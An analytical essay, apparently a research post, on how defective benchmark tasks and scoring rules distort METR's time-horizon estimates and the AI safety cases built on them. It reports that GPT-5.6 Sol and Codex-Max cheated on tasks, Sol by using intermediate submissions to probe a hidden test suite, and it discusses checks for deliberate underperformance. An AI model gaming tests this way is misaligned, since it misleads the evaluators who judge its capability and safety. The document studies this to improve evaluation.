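A broken five-minute task can make a strong model look more capable, while a broken ten-hour task makes it look less capable. The time-horizon formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there count heavily against a steep curve. The fitted curve becomes shallower and takes longer to fall to 50%, and the suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours whose results might pull it back down. When METR removed the short failures, the 50% horizon fell, but the 80% horizon almost doubled.

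The choice of tasks had the largest effect on a comparison between models. About 15% of the tasks are public. When METR used only the private ones, most models' time horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. If time horizons double every four months, a 40% drop equals about three months of progress.

Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 always completed one task that Opus 4.5 had never completed, and it did far better on three others. Training on the tasks could produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the result just reflects how much a few tasks can matter. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar research tasks elsewhere, so its high scores on these five are probably real.

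Other choices affect strong models more than weak ones, whichever developer made them. Fitting different curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the estimates of how long people take could make frontier horizons about 30% too high, although METR can't rule out anything from no effect to 60%. These errors made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so they would make a new model look too capable next to an old one, which is the safer direction for an error in a safety case.

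At least one correction raises the horizons, however. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's estimates of task length leave out, and the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving is therefore much more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon, and most safety cases are about one model.

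A lag in months is also a weak measure because it treats each doubling of the time horizon as an equal step. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to re-estimate the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The paper found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

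### Wide margins and other evidence

Safety evaluators can reasonably argue that a few bad tasks shouldn't change a decision. They leave a wide margin, look at several benchmarks and use expert judgement, rather than relying on a three-point difference between two scores.

For Codex-Max, correcting for the defects does not change METR's safety conclusion. METR recalculated the time horizon without the seven problematic tasks and counted the model's successful cheating as legitimate. The result was about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours, still below the 20 hours that METR considered too short to be dangerous. The six-month projection also stays below 20 hours under a similar adjustment, since raising 13 hours 25 minutes by 28% gives about 17 hours.

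METR also had evidence that didn't come from its automatic graders. Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of two programming projects that would take a person more than 20 hours, and METR scored the attempts by hand. METR also read samples of the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none. It had seen earlier agents do worse in messy real-world settings than on its benchmarks. A defect would have to hide a very large amount of ability to overturn this evidence.

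But the margin can run out. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the current rate is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it, and a few days later Anthropic said it had, based mainly on what it expects from future models.

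This threshold compares models, so uneven defects can affect it directly. Suppose a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, and the newest gained 20 in a year. If defects lower the newest model's score by three points, the measured gain is 17 and the ratio drops from 2 to 1.7. Inflated scores for the models at the end of the earlier period would also lower the ratio, by making the old rate look faster.

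Outsiders can't check how much this matters for Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Expert judgement is valuable here, but readers have to take it on trust.

Margins also disappear when models can complete nearly all the tasks in a test. By early 2026 even the new suite was nearly saturated, and METR now warns that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Claude Mythos Preview probably reached that level in April. At that level, only the few longest tasks can distinguish the best models. If there are ten such tasks and two are broken, those two make up less than 1% of the suite but 20% of the tasks that distinguish the models.

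METR has since moved towards other kinds of task. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update's full title also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged them and found none useful. Human judges can recognise good work that a rigid test would reject, but they might also prefer one model family's style.

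Averaging across several benchmarks helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose defects shift the gap between two models on each of five benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the shifts are independent, their average has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If they correlate at 0.5, perhaps because all five benchmarks use the same scaffold, the standard deviation is about 3.9 points. If a scaffold fault lowers one model's score by five points on every benchmark, averaging doesn't reduce the error. In its Codex-Max report, METR listed SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has since stopped reporting, among the scores that supported its conclusion.

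GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much weight the other evidence sometimes has to carry. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same scaffold. For example, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. Its horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
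| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

For Codex-Max, counting cheating as success raised the horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Flaws that let an agent cheat therefore affect one OpenAI model's score far more than another's. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable, since a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model might still be able to do it, so this usual rule may understate the ability of the models that cheat most.

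METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, since large jumps above the trend are rare. But the trend can only indicate what a typical new model would be like, and the test was meant to find out whether GPT-5.6 Sol was typical.
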